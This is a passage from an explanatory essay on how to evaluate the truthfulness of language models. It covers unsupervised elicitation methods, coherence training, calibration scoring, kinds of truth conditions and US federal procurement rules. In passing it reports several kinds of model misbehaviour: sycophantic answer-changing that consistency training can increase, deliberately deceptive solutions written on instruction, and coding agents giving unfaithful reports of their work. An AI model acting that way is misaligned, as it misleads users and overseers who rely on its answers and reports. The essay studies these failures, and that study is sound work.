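$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples})$$

x is an example, y is its label and D is the whole labelled set. The total is high if a single concept, such as "is true", explains all the labels, because the model can infer the concept from the other examples and use it to predict the hidden label.

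The second is logical consistency. The program counts contradictions, I(D), using simple rules, such as that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right. The overall score is:

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - I(D)$$

Wen and colleagues initially set α to 50. Suppose we have two pairs of contradictory claims. The first pair is "Webb launched before 2020" and "Webb launched in 2020 or later." The second is "Webb's mirror is narrower than Hubble's" and "Webb's mirror is not narrower than Hubble's." Exactly one claim in each pair is true. The table uses invented probabilities and counts each pair twice, as the paper's formula does.

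| Labels | Probability of each hidden label | 50 × sum of logarithms | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 90% | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| All reversed | 60% | −102.2 | 0 | −102.2 |
| One pair correct, one reversed | 50% | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
| "True" for everything | 95% | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The fully reversed set contains no contradictions, so it would pass a negation check. ICM gives it a low score only because the model learned from its training text to assign the word "True" a higher probability after true claims than after false ones.

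The last row wins despite its contradictions, because identical labels are very easy to predict. Wen and colleagues had a similar problem. The penalty alone left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly:

1. The program gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example, which may or may not have a label already. It favours unlabelled examples that have a logical connection to labelled ones.
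3. The model gives this example the label it finds most probable in light of all the others.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, the program tries every consistent way of labelling the two and keeps the one with the highest score.
5. If the overall score has risen, the program keeps the change. If the score has fallen by an amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T). T falls from 10 towards 0.01 during the search, so the program becomes stricter.

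Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, but this search needs only two to four steps per example. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

They tested ICM on TruthfulQA, on solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), on pairs of chatbot replies (Alpaca), and on pairs of blog posts where the task was to pick the one written by a man. The table gives the percentage of test examples that the trained models got right, with contrast-consistent search for comparison.

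| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 (one person's label per example) | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | not reported |

On the blog posts, five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so ICM brought out an ability the model could not have learned from their labels. The researchers at first thought the results were "too good to be true". They deleted the correct labels from the data file and ran the search again, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code on another model.

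Part of the TruthfulQA score may come from style, since labels that follow the wording of answers can also be predicted from one another. But the style classifier described in the first section reached only 69% on the benchmark's two-choice version, so style probably doesn't explain most of the result.

Wen and colleagues also made label sets that were as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors. Models learned less from these, probably because ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, match what the model already associates with correctness. This match helps training, but it also makes another consistency check on the same model unlikely to find the errors.

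Wen and colleagues then designed a task on which ICM should fail. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The researchers conclude that the method can bring out only concepts that are "salient" to the model, roughly those it would readily use to sort the examples.

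### When another feature is more salient than truth

The poem task is artificial, and truth is presumably more salient to a model than whether one person likes the sun. But truth also has to be more salient than everything else that varies across the examples. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this on political statements, mathematics and computer commands.

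They used bootstrapping, a related method that needs less compute, instead of ICM. In bootstrapping, the model labels the examples, then relabels them over several rounds, each time given its previous labels. Earlier work found these labels about as accurate as ICM's. They also tested several probes, including contrast-consistent search and easy-to-hard probes. An easy-to-hard probe is trained on correct labels for an easy task, here comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that it will also work on a harder one.

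The LIAR dataset contains statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels matched political leaning better than correctness. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the labels still matched political leaning better for every method except one group of probe ensembles. An evaluator who had only the labels from those other methods would have thought they separated true statements from false ones, when they came closer to separating statements by political leaning.

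The result was similar for comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better.

The researchers also added distractions to GSM8K, where the task was to pick the correct solution from two. Telling the model that a professor favoured one answer, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The professor's opinion is the most realistic of the three distractions, because people often tell a chatbot what they or someone else believes.

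The second challenge was unbalanced data. Someone looking for malicious computer commands will mostly have harmless ones to train on. The easy-to-hard probe doesn't use these training examples. When 99% or 100% of them were safe, it had an AUROC of 0.87 on the larger of two models, and no other method exceeded 0.75. On the smaller model, even the easy-to-hard probe reached only 0.67.

Unbalanced training data didn't always hurt, though. On GSM8K, two kinds of probe did at least as well when trained only on incorrect solutions as when trained on a balanced set, which surprised the researchers. The same probes did much worse when trained only on correct solutions.

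The third challenge was questions without a factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with statements of political values, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the values. They measured this with:

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

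G is the set of scores for mathematics, and X is an equal mixture of both kinds of score. The measure is 50% if the two kinds of score have the same distribution, and approaches 100% if the political scores are all in the middle. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method stayed below 60%, although some could tell right from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. A low figure can mean overconfidence, but a method can also get one by giving the two kinds of text different average scores, as contrast-consistent search did. In either case, an evaluator can't use the score to tell which claims have a factual answer, because a method like this could label "the best investment NASA has made" as confidently as it labels a sum.

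The researchers tried to improve the results in two ways. They combined many probes, since at least one might track truth. In one version, each new probe gets a vote of +1 if it agrees with the existing group on more than half the examples and −1 otherwise. They also combined the unsupervised methods with easy-to-hard training, in the hope that the easy labels would rule out irrelevant features. Both approaches sometimes helped, and ensembles were the one exception on LIAR, but neither was reliable across the three challenges.

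These experiments used Llama 3.1 models from 2024, without written reasoning, and some of the mixtures were unrealistic, as the researchers acknowledge. Factual correctness might be more salient in a newer model. But an evaluator would need labels to check this, and Canavan and colleagues warn that without them a failure can remain "silent". Their own tests of the unsupervised probes also used some ground truth. Such a probe separates the examples into two groups without indicating which group is true, so the researchers chose the direction with the higher AUROC.

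### The case for trusting the model's prior

ICM works far better than the counting argument about consistent patterns would suggest. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is because the supervision is already in the pretrained model, which has learned from a vast amount of text about the world. ICM uses no new labels, but it depends on what the model learned before the search began.

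They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the model, which is called the prior:

$$\chi = \log_2 P(a_1) + \log_2 P(a_2 \mid a_1) + \log_2 P(a_3 \mid a_1, a_2) + \cdots$$

ICM's mutual predictability is similar but conditions each answer on all the others, not just the earlier ones.

The most coherent set of answers needn't contain the most probable answer to each question. In their example, a model predicts which sauces someone uses on burgers and on fries. Considered separately, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise on burgers (0.35 against 0.3), and ketchup is more likely than mayonnaise on fries. But the model gives mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries a joint probability of only 0.175, against 0.3 for mayonnaise on both, so mayonnaise on both is the more coherent pair. If the true answers support one another in this way, searching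 for coherence can correct answers that the model would get wrong one at a time.

Qiu and colleagues consider a learner that has a few correct labels and prefers answers that are probable under some prior. They prove that a lower bound on the learner's accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. They take a pretrained model to be the closest prior available. They acknowledge that the bound applies to the worst cases, that a method can have the best bound without being the best in practice, and that they haven't compared their method with rival methods.

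Applying the theorem to language models is the weaker part of the argument. The theorem requires a prior close to the correct answers, but a pretrained model approximates the text that people write. That text matches the correct answers only to the extent that people write what is true.

In one of their experiments, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and, when instructed, wrong but convincing ones. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters then judged them. When it judged solutions one at a time, it rated the deceptive ones as more probable than the honest ones. But when it read roughly five related solutions together, the honest ones supported one another more. This is good evidence that coherence can reveal errors a weak judge would otherwise miss, at least when the errors are improvised. They were improvised here because GPT-5 was told to make each solution convincing,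 not to build one false system of mathematics across all of them.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more broadly that developers should train models for consistency. Some failures are visible only across several answers. If a model changes its answer when the user expresses a preference, each reply may look reasonable alone. They propose adding a consistency term to ordinary training:

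$$\max_\theta \; \left[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]\right]$$

L measures how well the model, with parameters θ, does on ordinary training data or rewards. φ is 0 if a group of answers is consistent and −1 if it isn't, and λ sets how much consistency matters. Pres and colleagues keep L because consistency alone has trivial solutions, such as a model that never contradicts itself because it answers "I have no comment" to everything.

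The consistency term is limited because it would spread the consequences of a falsehood through the model's answers just as it would spread those of a fact. In one of their examples, a model learns the statement "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan" and should then reject claims that contradict it, but the statement is false because Japan has had several emperors since Meiji.

Pres and colleagues accept several such limits. They acknowledge that teaching a model to state how often it is right requires an outside source of correct answers, and that consistent behaviour doesn't guarantee honesty. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made models more sycophantic. Their proposal is therefore reasonable as a supplement to ground truth, but it doesn't support replacing ground truth with consistency.

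### Which errors the prior would share

Qiu and colleagues respond to the objection that their method might settle on a coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They answer that pretraining includes so much evidence against most conspiracy theories that these get low coherence from the start. They add that the true set of answers must be more coherent than the average set drawn from the prior, or the search may settle on a falsehood.

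Two invented cases show what this condition requires. In both, the model answers ten yes-or-no questions and is right on each one either 70% or 30% of the time.

- In the first case, the model is right with probability 0.7 on each question, and its errors are independent. The wholly true set has a coherence of −5.1, against an average of −8.8, and no other set is more coherent. The search finds it and gets all ten answers right.
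- In the second case, the ten questions concern one folk belief. The model answers all ten as a believer would with probability 0.7, and all ten correctly with probability 0.3. The true set has a coherence of −1.7, against an average of −0.9, so the condition fails. The search settles on the folk belief and gets all ten wrong, whereas a single draw from the model would have had a 30% chance of being entirely right.

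The search removes scattered errors and strengthens systematic ones. On TruthfulQA, ICM scored within about a point of training on correct labels, which shows that popular misconceptions aren't always systematic in this sense, perhaps because the training text also contained many corrections. The questions had been public for years and may have been in Llama's training text, which Wen and colleagues couldn't inspect, though the model scored only about 60% before ICM.

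The danger is greatest where the text contains few corrections, such as when experts share a mistake or nearly everything written on a subject comes from one source. Qiu and colleagues suggest that being plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful. Krestnikov's small models are a counterexample, because in them the truth had no advantage over a coherent false rule.

People have the same difficulty in these cases. Wen and colleagues' blog task was hard for the annotators, but the posts contained clues that a model could learn to use. A model's prior may well label examples better than people who miss such clues, but it doesn't contain evidence that nobody has yet. Qiu and colleagues give the moral defence of slavery as an example of a false system that people rejected because it clashed with new observations and ideas. But a search over a fixed prior doesn't collect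 outside evidence such as new observations.

A search for coherence can also go too far. Qiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrite its answers to twelve scientific and four emotional questions, with its other answers in view. After 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers had taken on the style of the emotional ones. The answer on photosynthesis included "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues describe this setup as lightly cherry-picked, but the convergence on one style resembles the salience problem in the LIAR tests.

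They recommend stopping the search when accuracy or readability begins to fall, so someone again has to measure both. In their test with a small Llama model on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round in each run averaged 45.9% and came about halfway through. That peak is partly luck, because it is the highest of many noisy scores. Only someone with the correct answers could have known to stop there.

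### Higher ratings without better forecasts

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a 2026 forum study, tests whether mutual predictability can measure good reasoning in open-ended answers. It lists seven ways of failing to seek the truth, including inconsistent beliefs, sycophancy and repeating common wisdom, and looks for a way to measure each.

The researchers measured inconsistency by testing how well a separate judge model could predict a model's answer to one question from its answers to others. The results correlated strongly with LMArena ratings, which come from people voting for the better of two chatbot answers. Differences in length and style didn't explain the correlation.

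LMArena ratings record which answers people prefer. A voter who doesn't know when Webb launched can still prefer the clearer or friendlier answer, and the study lists excessive concern with acceptability as one of its seven failures. Still, the ratings probably reflect more than taste. Pretrained models made the best judges, followed by models trained to reason and then models trained on human preferences. If mutual predictability measured only what people like, that last group should have done best. Qiu and colleagues found the same order when they compared the effect of judge size, using answers from eight models, and treated the ratings as a measure of truthfulness. But stronger models tend to be better at many things, so a correlation with their ratings can't separate truthfulness from their other strengths.

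The study's training experiments are more informative because some of them used real outcomes. The researchers trained models on one measure and tested them on the others. About half of the combinations had no effect or made things worse, and none improved forecasting accuracy. Training directly on forecasting accuracy did improve forecasts of the same kind, and also made the models' forecasting answers more consistent. Training for consistency didn't improve forecasting accuracy, which fits Paleka and colleagues' finding that making forecasts more consistent didn't reliably make them more accurate.

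The study describes itself as preliminary. In one other case, consistency training did improve how clearly models handled difficult conceptual questions. A judge model scored that improvement, and its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.6.

### Separating claims from facts

The methods so far treat the training text as evidence about the world without recording where each statement came from. If a thousand web pages repeat a false claim, these methods assign it a higher probability. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the Scientist AI, mentioned earlier, on a dataset that separates "someone claimed X" from "X".

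Most text would enter the dataset as a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. A record could have factual status only if it was a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone had actually run, or a proven statement. The system could also use the factual form for hypotheses, whose truth it would have to estimate. The telescope examples would come out roughly like this:

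| Material | How the system would treat it |
|---|---|
| A tracking station measures Webb's distance | Factual observation |
| A web page gives 24 December as the launch date | "This page stated, on this date, that Webb launched on 24 December" |
| A user writes that Webb is NASA's best investment | "This user said that Webb is NASA's best investment" |
| Webb launched on 24 December | Hypothesis with an estimated probability |

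The second record is true even though the web page is wrong, so the system can learn from it without accepting the date. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The dataset would record that the society's website made this claim in 2025. The claim itself would be a separate hypothesis, and very improbable because it conflicts with most of the other data.

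This only works if "Webb launched on 24 December", in the factual form, comes to mean that Webb launched on 24 December. It could instead come to mean "people say that Webb launched on 24 December", which would also help to predict the text of web pages. Bengio and colleagues write that the wording can't determine the meaning, and that the "broader pattern of contextualized evidence" has to do so.

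They expect this to happen in three ways. Whenever a source claims X, the system must consider "X is true" as one possible explanation of the claim, which trains it on the factual form even on subjects without measurements. Measurements and proofs, where they exist, train the factual form directly. And because sentences share words and grammar, what the system learns from measured facts should carry over to statements nobody has measured.

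This is plausible for a launch date, because a single event in December 2021 explains the tracking data, the photographs and the news reports better than a separate explanation for each would. Bengio and colleagues assume that factual explanations will usually be better than the alternatives because they are simpler and cover more of the data. They have not proved this and present it as a premise for experiments to check. The premise is least secure where the data contain only claims, since a shared tradition can be as simple an explanation as the truth for why many people say the same thing. They say that the system should then report uncertainty or decline to answer.

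The design also depends on human judgment about what is true. Someone has to decide which instruments and proofs to trust, and Bengio and colleagues allow the designers to label some scientific statements as factual. For value judgments, such as the one about NASA's best investment, they promise only a correct record that someone said it.

Nobody can yet test whether the meanings would be anchored as intended, because the paper specifies requirements for sorting the data but gives no completed algorithm. Bengio and colleagues don't plan to build the system on an existing language model, but they suggest that training one on data sorted this way could show whether the approach improves accuracy.

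## Which truth conditions different claims need

An evaluator has to sort a model's claims by what would make them true, because checking a launch date takes different evidence from checking a forecast. This differs from what Bengio and colleagues propose, which is sorting a model's training data by where each statement came from. The six claims in the telescope answer need six different kinds of truth condition. Claims about documents, mathematics, probabilities and causes, which appear in other answers, need four more, making ten in all.

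| Kind of claim | Example | True if | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact or date | "Webb launched on 25 December 2021" | A particular event happened at a particular time | Records of the event |
| Quantity or vague term | "It sits about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth" | The measured value lies within a stated tolerance | A measurement |
| Changing fact | "It is the largest telescope in space" | The description holds on a stated date | A source that was current on that date |
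| Content of a document | "The press release gives the date as 24 December" | The document states or implies it | The document |
| Mathematics or code | "This function sorts any list of numbers" | The statement follows from the definitions, or the program does what its specification requires | A proof checker or tests |
| Prediction | "It will still be working in 2040" | The outcome meets criteria written in advance | Waiting |
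| Probability | "It has a 70% chance of working in 2040" | No single outcome decides | The outcomes of many such claims |
| Cause or disputed question | "Minimum wage laws raise unemployment" | The outcome would have been different without the cause | Experiments and comparisons, if anything does |
| Value judgement | "It is the best investment NASA has made" | Philosophers disagree | A standard of value, if someone supplies one |
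| Report about the model itself | "I checked NASA's website for this" | The model did it, or was in that state | Logs for actions; no agreed check for inner states |

### Facts, quantities and dates

A truth condition for a single fact has to identify the thing, the event and the time. Webb's launch date depends on the time zone. The rocket left French Guiana at 12:20 Coordinated Universal Time on 25 December, when it was already the 26th in New Zealand, so a New Zealander who remembers watching the launch on the 26th is right. Questions about people go wrong more often, usually because two people share a name and the evaluator looks up the wrong one.

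Benchmarks test this kind of claim more than any other, because one short answer is enough. OpenAI uses SimpleQA, which has four thousand factual questions, and PersonQA, which covers publicly known facts about people. It reports how often a model is right separately from how often it makes something up. This matters because both can increase together, as they did when OpenAI's o3, from 2025, tended to make more claims than the earlier o1 and so made more accurate and more inaccurate ones.

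Quantities need a tolerance, meaning how far the stated value v may be from the measured value m:

$$|v - m| \le t$$

Webb travels around L2 about once every six months, so its distance from Earth keeps changing and is rarely exactly 1.5 million kilometres. With a tolerance of 10%, "about 1.5 million" is true whenever the distance is between 1.35 and 1.65 million. The meaning of "about" doesn't determine whether the tolerance should be 10% or 5%, so an evaluator should fix it before she sees any answers. Otherwise she may adjust it until a favoured model passes. Having no tolerance at all is also a mistake, because a script that looks for "1.5 million kilometres" will reject "930,000 miles", which is nearly the same distance.

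Vague claims may not suit a yes-or-no verdict. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could give a statement like "It will happen around 2pm" an accuracy score between 0 and 1. The statement might score close to 1 if the event happened at 2:05 and much lower if it happened at 2:40. Scoring this way avoids a sharp boundary at an arbitrary minute. They admit that evaluators may find it harder to give such scores consistently than to say which of two statements is more accurate.

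Some claims are true on one day and false on another. "Webb has been in space for four years" became true on 25 December 2025 and stops being true a year later. The natural date to judge such a claim by is the date of the answer, since that is when the user relies on it. An outdated claim is still false, even if the error is excusable because the model learned its facts two years earlier. Tests typically go wrong here because the answer key is outdated. A key written in 2024 and never updated rewards models with old information and penalises those that looked up the current answer.

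### Claims about a supplied document

Suppose a user asks a model to summarize a press release that wrongly gives Webb's launch date as 24 December. The sentence "The press release says that Webb launched on 24 December" is true. "Webb launched on 24 December" matches the source but is false. A summary that corrects the date to the 25th without saying so is true but unfaithful to the document.

The evaluator has to decide whether the user wanted a faithful account of a source or the truth about the world. A lawyer who asks what a contract says needs a faithful account, even of a clause that rests on a mistake. If a student asks when the James Webb Space Telescope launched, the answer should be the actual date. Many tests of summaries measure only whether the source supports the summary, so a high score is weak evidence of truth if the sources are unreliable.

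A claim can also lack support in more than one way. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, cite an earlier benchmark, RAGTruth, which separates statements that conflict with the source from those the source doesn't support. If the press release never mentions the width of Webb's mirror, a summary that gives it as 6.5 metres adds a true but unsupported detail. An evaluator who groups this detail with false additions will count a correct fact as an invention.

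### Mathematics and code

In mathematics, a program can sometimes determine whether a claim is true. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in the formal language of Lean, a proof checker, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that in November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. Both proofs came with versions for Lean.

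The theorem concerns the permanent, a number computed from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of a large grid is fairly easy to compute, but according to the theorem, no method that only adds and multiplies can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the grid's size.

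Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone who knows the subject has to read the definitions to check that the statement means VP ≠ VNP. If the definitions had allowed a computation to use only the constants 0, 1 and −1, Lean would still have accepted a valid proof, but the theorem would have been weaker because it would have left open whether other constants help.

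A formal statement can also differ from the original claim in a much simpler way. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A model's claim that "a − b is never negative" is false in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean will accept a proof of it if someone translates it using natural numbers. Proof checkers are still very useful because reading the definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof.

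For code, the specification serves as the formal statement. "This function sorts any list of numbers" is true if, for every list, the function returns the same numbers in order. A test run can show that the tests pass, but not that the function works, because tests try only some lists. A function that drops repeated numbers will pass fifty tests if none of the fifty lists contains a repeat. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, applies a model's change to the program and runs tests. Yang and colleagues cite later work that investigated incorrect changes the benchmark had counted as solutions.

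### Predictions and probabilities

A prediction needs resolution criteria, which are rules, written before the outcome, for what will count as the prediction coming true. For the claim that the Webb telescope will still be working in 2040, the rule might be "True if NASA or a successor publishes data from at least one observation of the sky that Webb made during 2040."

Each detail of these criteria can change the verdict. If Webb fails in March 2040, the claim is true under these criteria but would be false under criteria that require it to be working on 31 December. These criteria require only one of the four instruments to work, but another evaluator might require all four. Criteria usually fail because of an outcome that nobody thought of. For example, if NASA runs out of money and switches Webb off while it is in perfect order, the claim is false under these criteria, although someone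 could reasonably say that Webb still worked.

The evaluator then has to wait about fourteen years. In the meantime, she can leave the claim out of the score or judge whether it was reasonable. Evans and colleagues give the example of a claim about the weather on a particular day next year. Evaluators can estimate the chances from the location's usual weather and compare the claim with that estimate. This assesses the model's confidence, but a claim that passes can still turn out false.

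A prediction with a probability attached is harder to refute. If a model gives Webb a 70% chance of working in 2040 and it fails in 2035, the model may still have been right to say 70%. The evaluator needs many such claims and a score for all of them together. The usual choice is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It is the average of the squared errors that an earlier section used to compare forecasts:

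$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the probability given to claim i, and oᵢ is 1 if the claim turned out true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and giving every claim a probability of 50% results in a score of 0.25.

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives claims match how often those claims are true, so that about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability turn out true. Calibration is only part of a good score. Suppose three models judge the same 100 claims, half of which are true.

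| Model | Probabilities | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for every claim | Yes | 0.25 |
| B | 90% for 50 claims, of which 45 are true; 10% for the other 50, of which 5 are true | Yes | 0.09 |
| C | 100% for B's first 50 claims and 0% for the others | No | 0.10 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated and tells the user nothing about any particular claim. Model C is overconfident but almost as useful as B. A standard way of splitting the score shows why. Put all the claims that received the same probability pₖ into one group, and let nₖ be the size of the group, ōₖ the share of it that is true, and ō the share of all the claims that is true. Then:

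$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k - \bar{o}_k)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k - \bar{o})^2 + \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

The first term measures miscalibration, which is 0 for A and B and 0.01 for C. The second rewards a model for separating true claims from false ones, and is 0 for A and 0.16 for B and C. The third depends only on the questions, and is 0.25 for all three models. Models tested on different sets of questions may therefore get different Brier scores because of the questions alone.

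Calibration also takes a lot of data to measure. A perfectly calibrated model that assigns 70% probability to each of ten unrelated claims will get five to nine of them right about 92% of the time, so ten claims are too few to distinguish it from a model that is somewhat over- or underconfident.

Most hedges in ordinary answers have no numbers. "Webb will probably be working in 2040" needs a probability range, perhaps 55% to 90%, before anyone can score it. "Webb may fail before 2040" is compatible with almost any outcome, so a model could fill an answer with such claims and never be wrong. The common mistake is to mark a "probably" claim false whenever the event doesn't happen.

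Evans and colleagues add that stating a probability doesn't make a claim modest. Someone who claims to have weighed all the evidence and found that God is exactly 72% likely to exist is making a very confident claim. An evaluator who thought the number was too high or too low could fault it.

### Causes and questions that divide experts

A causal claim depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. "Minimum wage laws raise unemployment" is true if unemployment is higher with such laws than it would have been without them. This still leaves open questions such as which workers count, how large a rise matters and how soon it has to appear. Researchers can test the claim indirectly, by running an experiment or comparing places that are alike except for the law. The typical mistake is to treat a correlation as proof of causation. For instance, if unemployment rose after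 the law passed, a recession may have caused the rise.

Experts can agree on every detail of the truth condition and still disagree about what the comparisons show. Evans and colleagues give the minimum wage and how common life is in the universe as examples. On such questions, people can confidently hold contradictory answers without either side having made an obvious error.

One proposal is that evaluators should penalise overconfidence on disputed questions instead of picking a side. A model that flatly states that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment would fail. It could pass by saying that such laws don't seem to reduce employment much in most places, and that many people read the evidence differently. The condition is then whether the model's confidence fits the evidence, rather than whether its claim about employment is true. Users could still learn a good deal, because many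 claims around a disputed question are easy to check, such as what surveys of economists have found.

The rule would apply to settled questions too. Evans and colleagues would let a model say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it adds that almost every scientist disagrees, because even a consensus can be wrong and someone has to be free to challenge it. One risk they see is that models might add caveats to every sentence, though they expect users to prefer models that don't. Another is that models might deceive users skilfully despite the caveats, so the rule could require a model to state the consensus whenever it departs from it. Expressing doubt can also mislead. If a model that is plainly well informed says it has no idea whether evolution happened, a user may conclude that biologists don't know either.

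The more serious objection is that the rule gives evaluators a great deal of discretion over which questions count as settled and how much confidence is too much. Evaluators with a political aim could call their own view settled, so that models may assert it flatly, and call the opposing view contested, so that models have to hedge it. Evans and colleagues count a question as settled if it is uncontroversial among the vast majority of those who have thoroughly investigated it, but someone still has to decide who has investigated it thoroughly.

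They take this seriously. They warn that political interests could capture the evaluating body and use it for censorship or propaganda, and that society's idea of what is true could harden by accident. They propose several safeguards:

- The developer and the AI system can present evidence for a disputed statement.
- At least in some cases, evaluators publish detailed reasons for the verdict.
- Many verdicts are provisional. Evaluators keep reviewing them, don't tie themselves closely to precedent, and where possible reverse a penalty if the statement later turns out to be true.
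- Models remain free to propose unconventional views with suitable caveats.
- The rules apply to AI systems and don't restrict what people may say.

Most of these limit the damage from honest mistakes better than from capture, because a captured body would also run its own reviews. Publishing the reasons is probably the best protection, since outsiders can check them without the body's cooperation.

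### The federal "truth-seeking" requirement

The United States government now buys language models under a rule of this sort. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells agencies to buy only models that follow two principles, ideological neutrality and truth-seeking. The truth-seeking principle says that models "shall be truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must also put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. That last duty is close to Evans and colleagues' rule against overconfidence.

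The order covers what the government buys, not what companies sell to the public. It doesn't define "truthful" or specify who decides whether an answer is truthful. It called for guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that would avoid "over-prescription".

OMB's December 2025 guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, relies mainly on documentation from vendors. Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, a document such as a system card that describes the model and its test results, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. For some uses, an agency may ask for more, including benchmark scores for honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions. The memo doesn't name a benchmark or set a passing score. Its rules don't apply to national security systems, and they expire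 after two years unless OMB extends them.

Agencies have filled in the details differently. The Department of Energy's letter of the same title (2026) defines truth-seeking as being "oriented toward generating factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations". This definition describes the system's general tendency but sets no condition that a single answer must meet. Contractors must test their models on "appropriate benchmarks" and verify every year that they still comply. The department can withhold payment if a contractor doesn't fix a violation. The Pentagon then issued contract templates in October 2026 that each branch can adapt to its own purchases (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

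A clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. Contractors have seven days to report a change that makes the outputs materially less truthful. The government may run automated assessments for truthfulness, bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time.

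An earlier draft, from June, would have let the government test models without warning and without disclosing its benchmarks in advance, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. The software trade group BSA asked for widely available evaluation methods instead. Keeping a test secret prevents developers from training a model to pass it, but also prevents contractors from disputing its truth conditions.

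The worry about discretion has come up here too. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the final clause a better balance than earlier drafts. He still thinks an administration with a political agenda could interpret its language on accuracy and objectivity broadly and pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says she doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and that it could mean very different things to different people. None of these documents includes most of the safeguards that Evans and colleagues proposed, such as published reasons for each verdict. A formal rulemaking is still to come, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so the GSA's terms may change.

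### Value judgements

People who agreed on every fact about the Webb telescope's cost and discoveries could still disagree about whether it is the best investment NASA has made. Philosophers dispute whether such a claim has a truth condition.

Realists think some investments are better than others regardless of anyone's opinion, so the claim is true if Webb really is the best of them. This is hard to establish, because no instrument measures value and careful people who weigh the same considerations reach different conclusions. A realist evaluator would probably treat the claim like the one about the minimum wage and mark the model down for stating it so confidently. Error theorists, following J. L. Mackie, agree with realists about what moral claims mean but think nothing in the world makes them true. If we extend this view to all value judgements, the telescope claim is false, and so is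 every other claim of its kind. The benchmark's score would then depend on how often users ask for opinions.

Relativists hold that a value judgement is true or false only relative to a standard. Webb might be NASA's best investment if judged by what it has taught astronomers, and a weather satellite the best if judged by lives saved, so two people who name different investments could both be right. Critics reply that people who argue about whether Webb was worth the money seem to disagree, and it is hard to see what they disagree about if each claim is true by its speaker's own standard.

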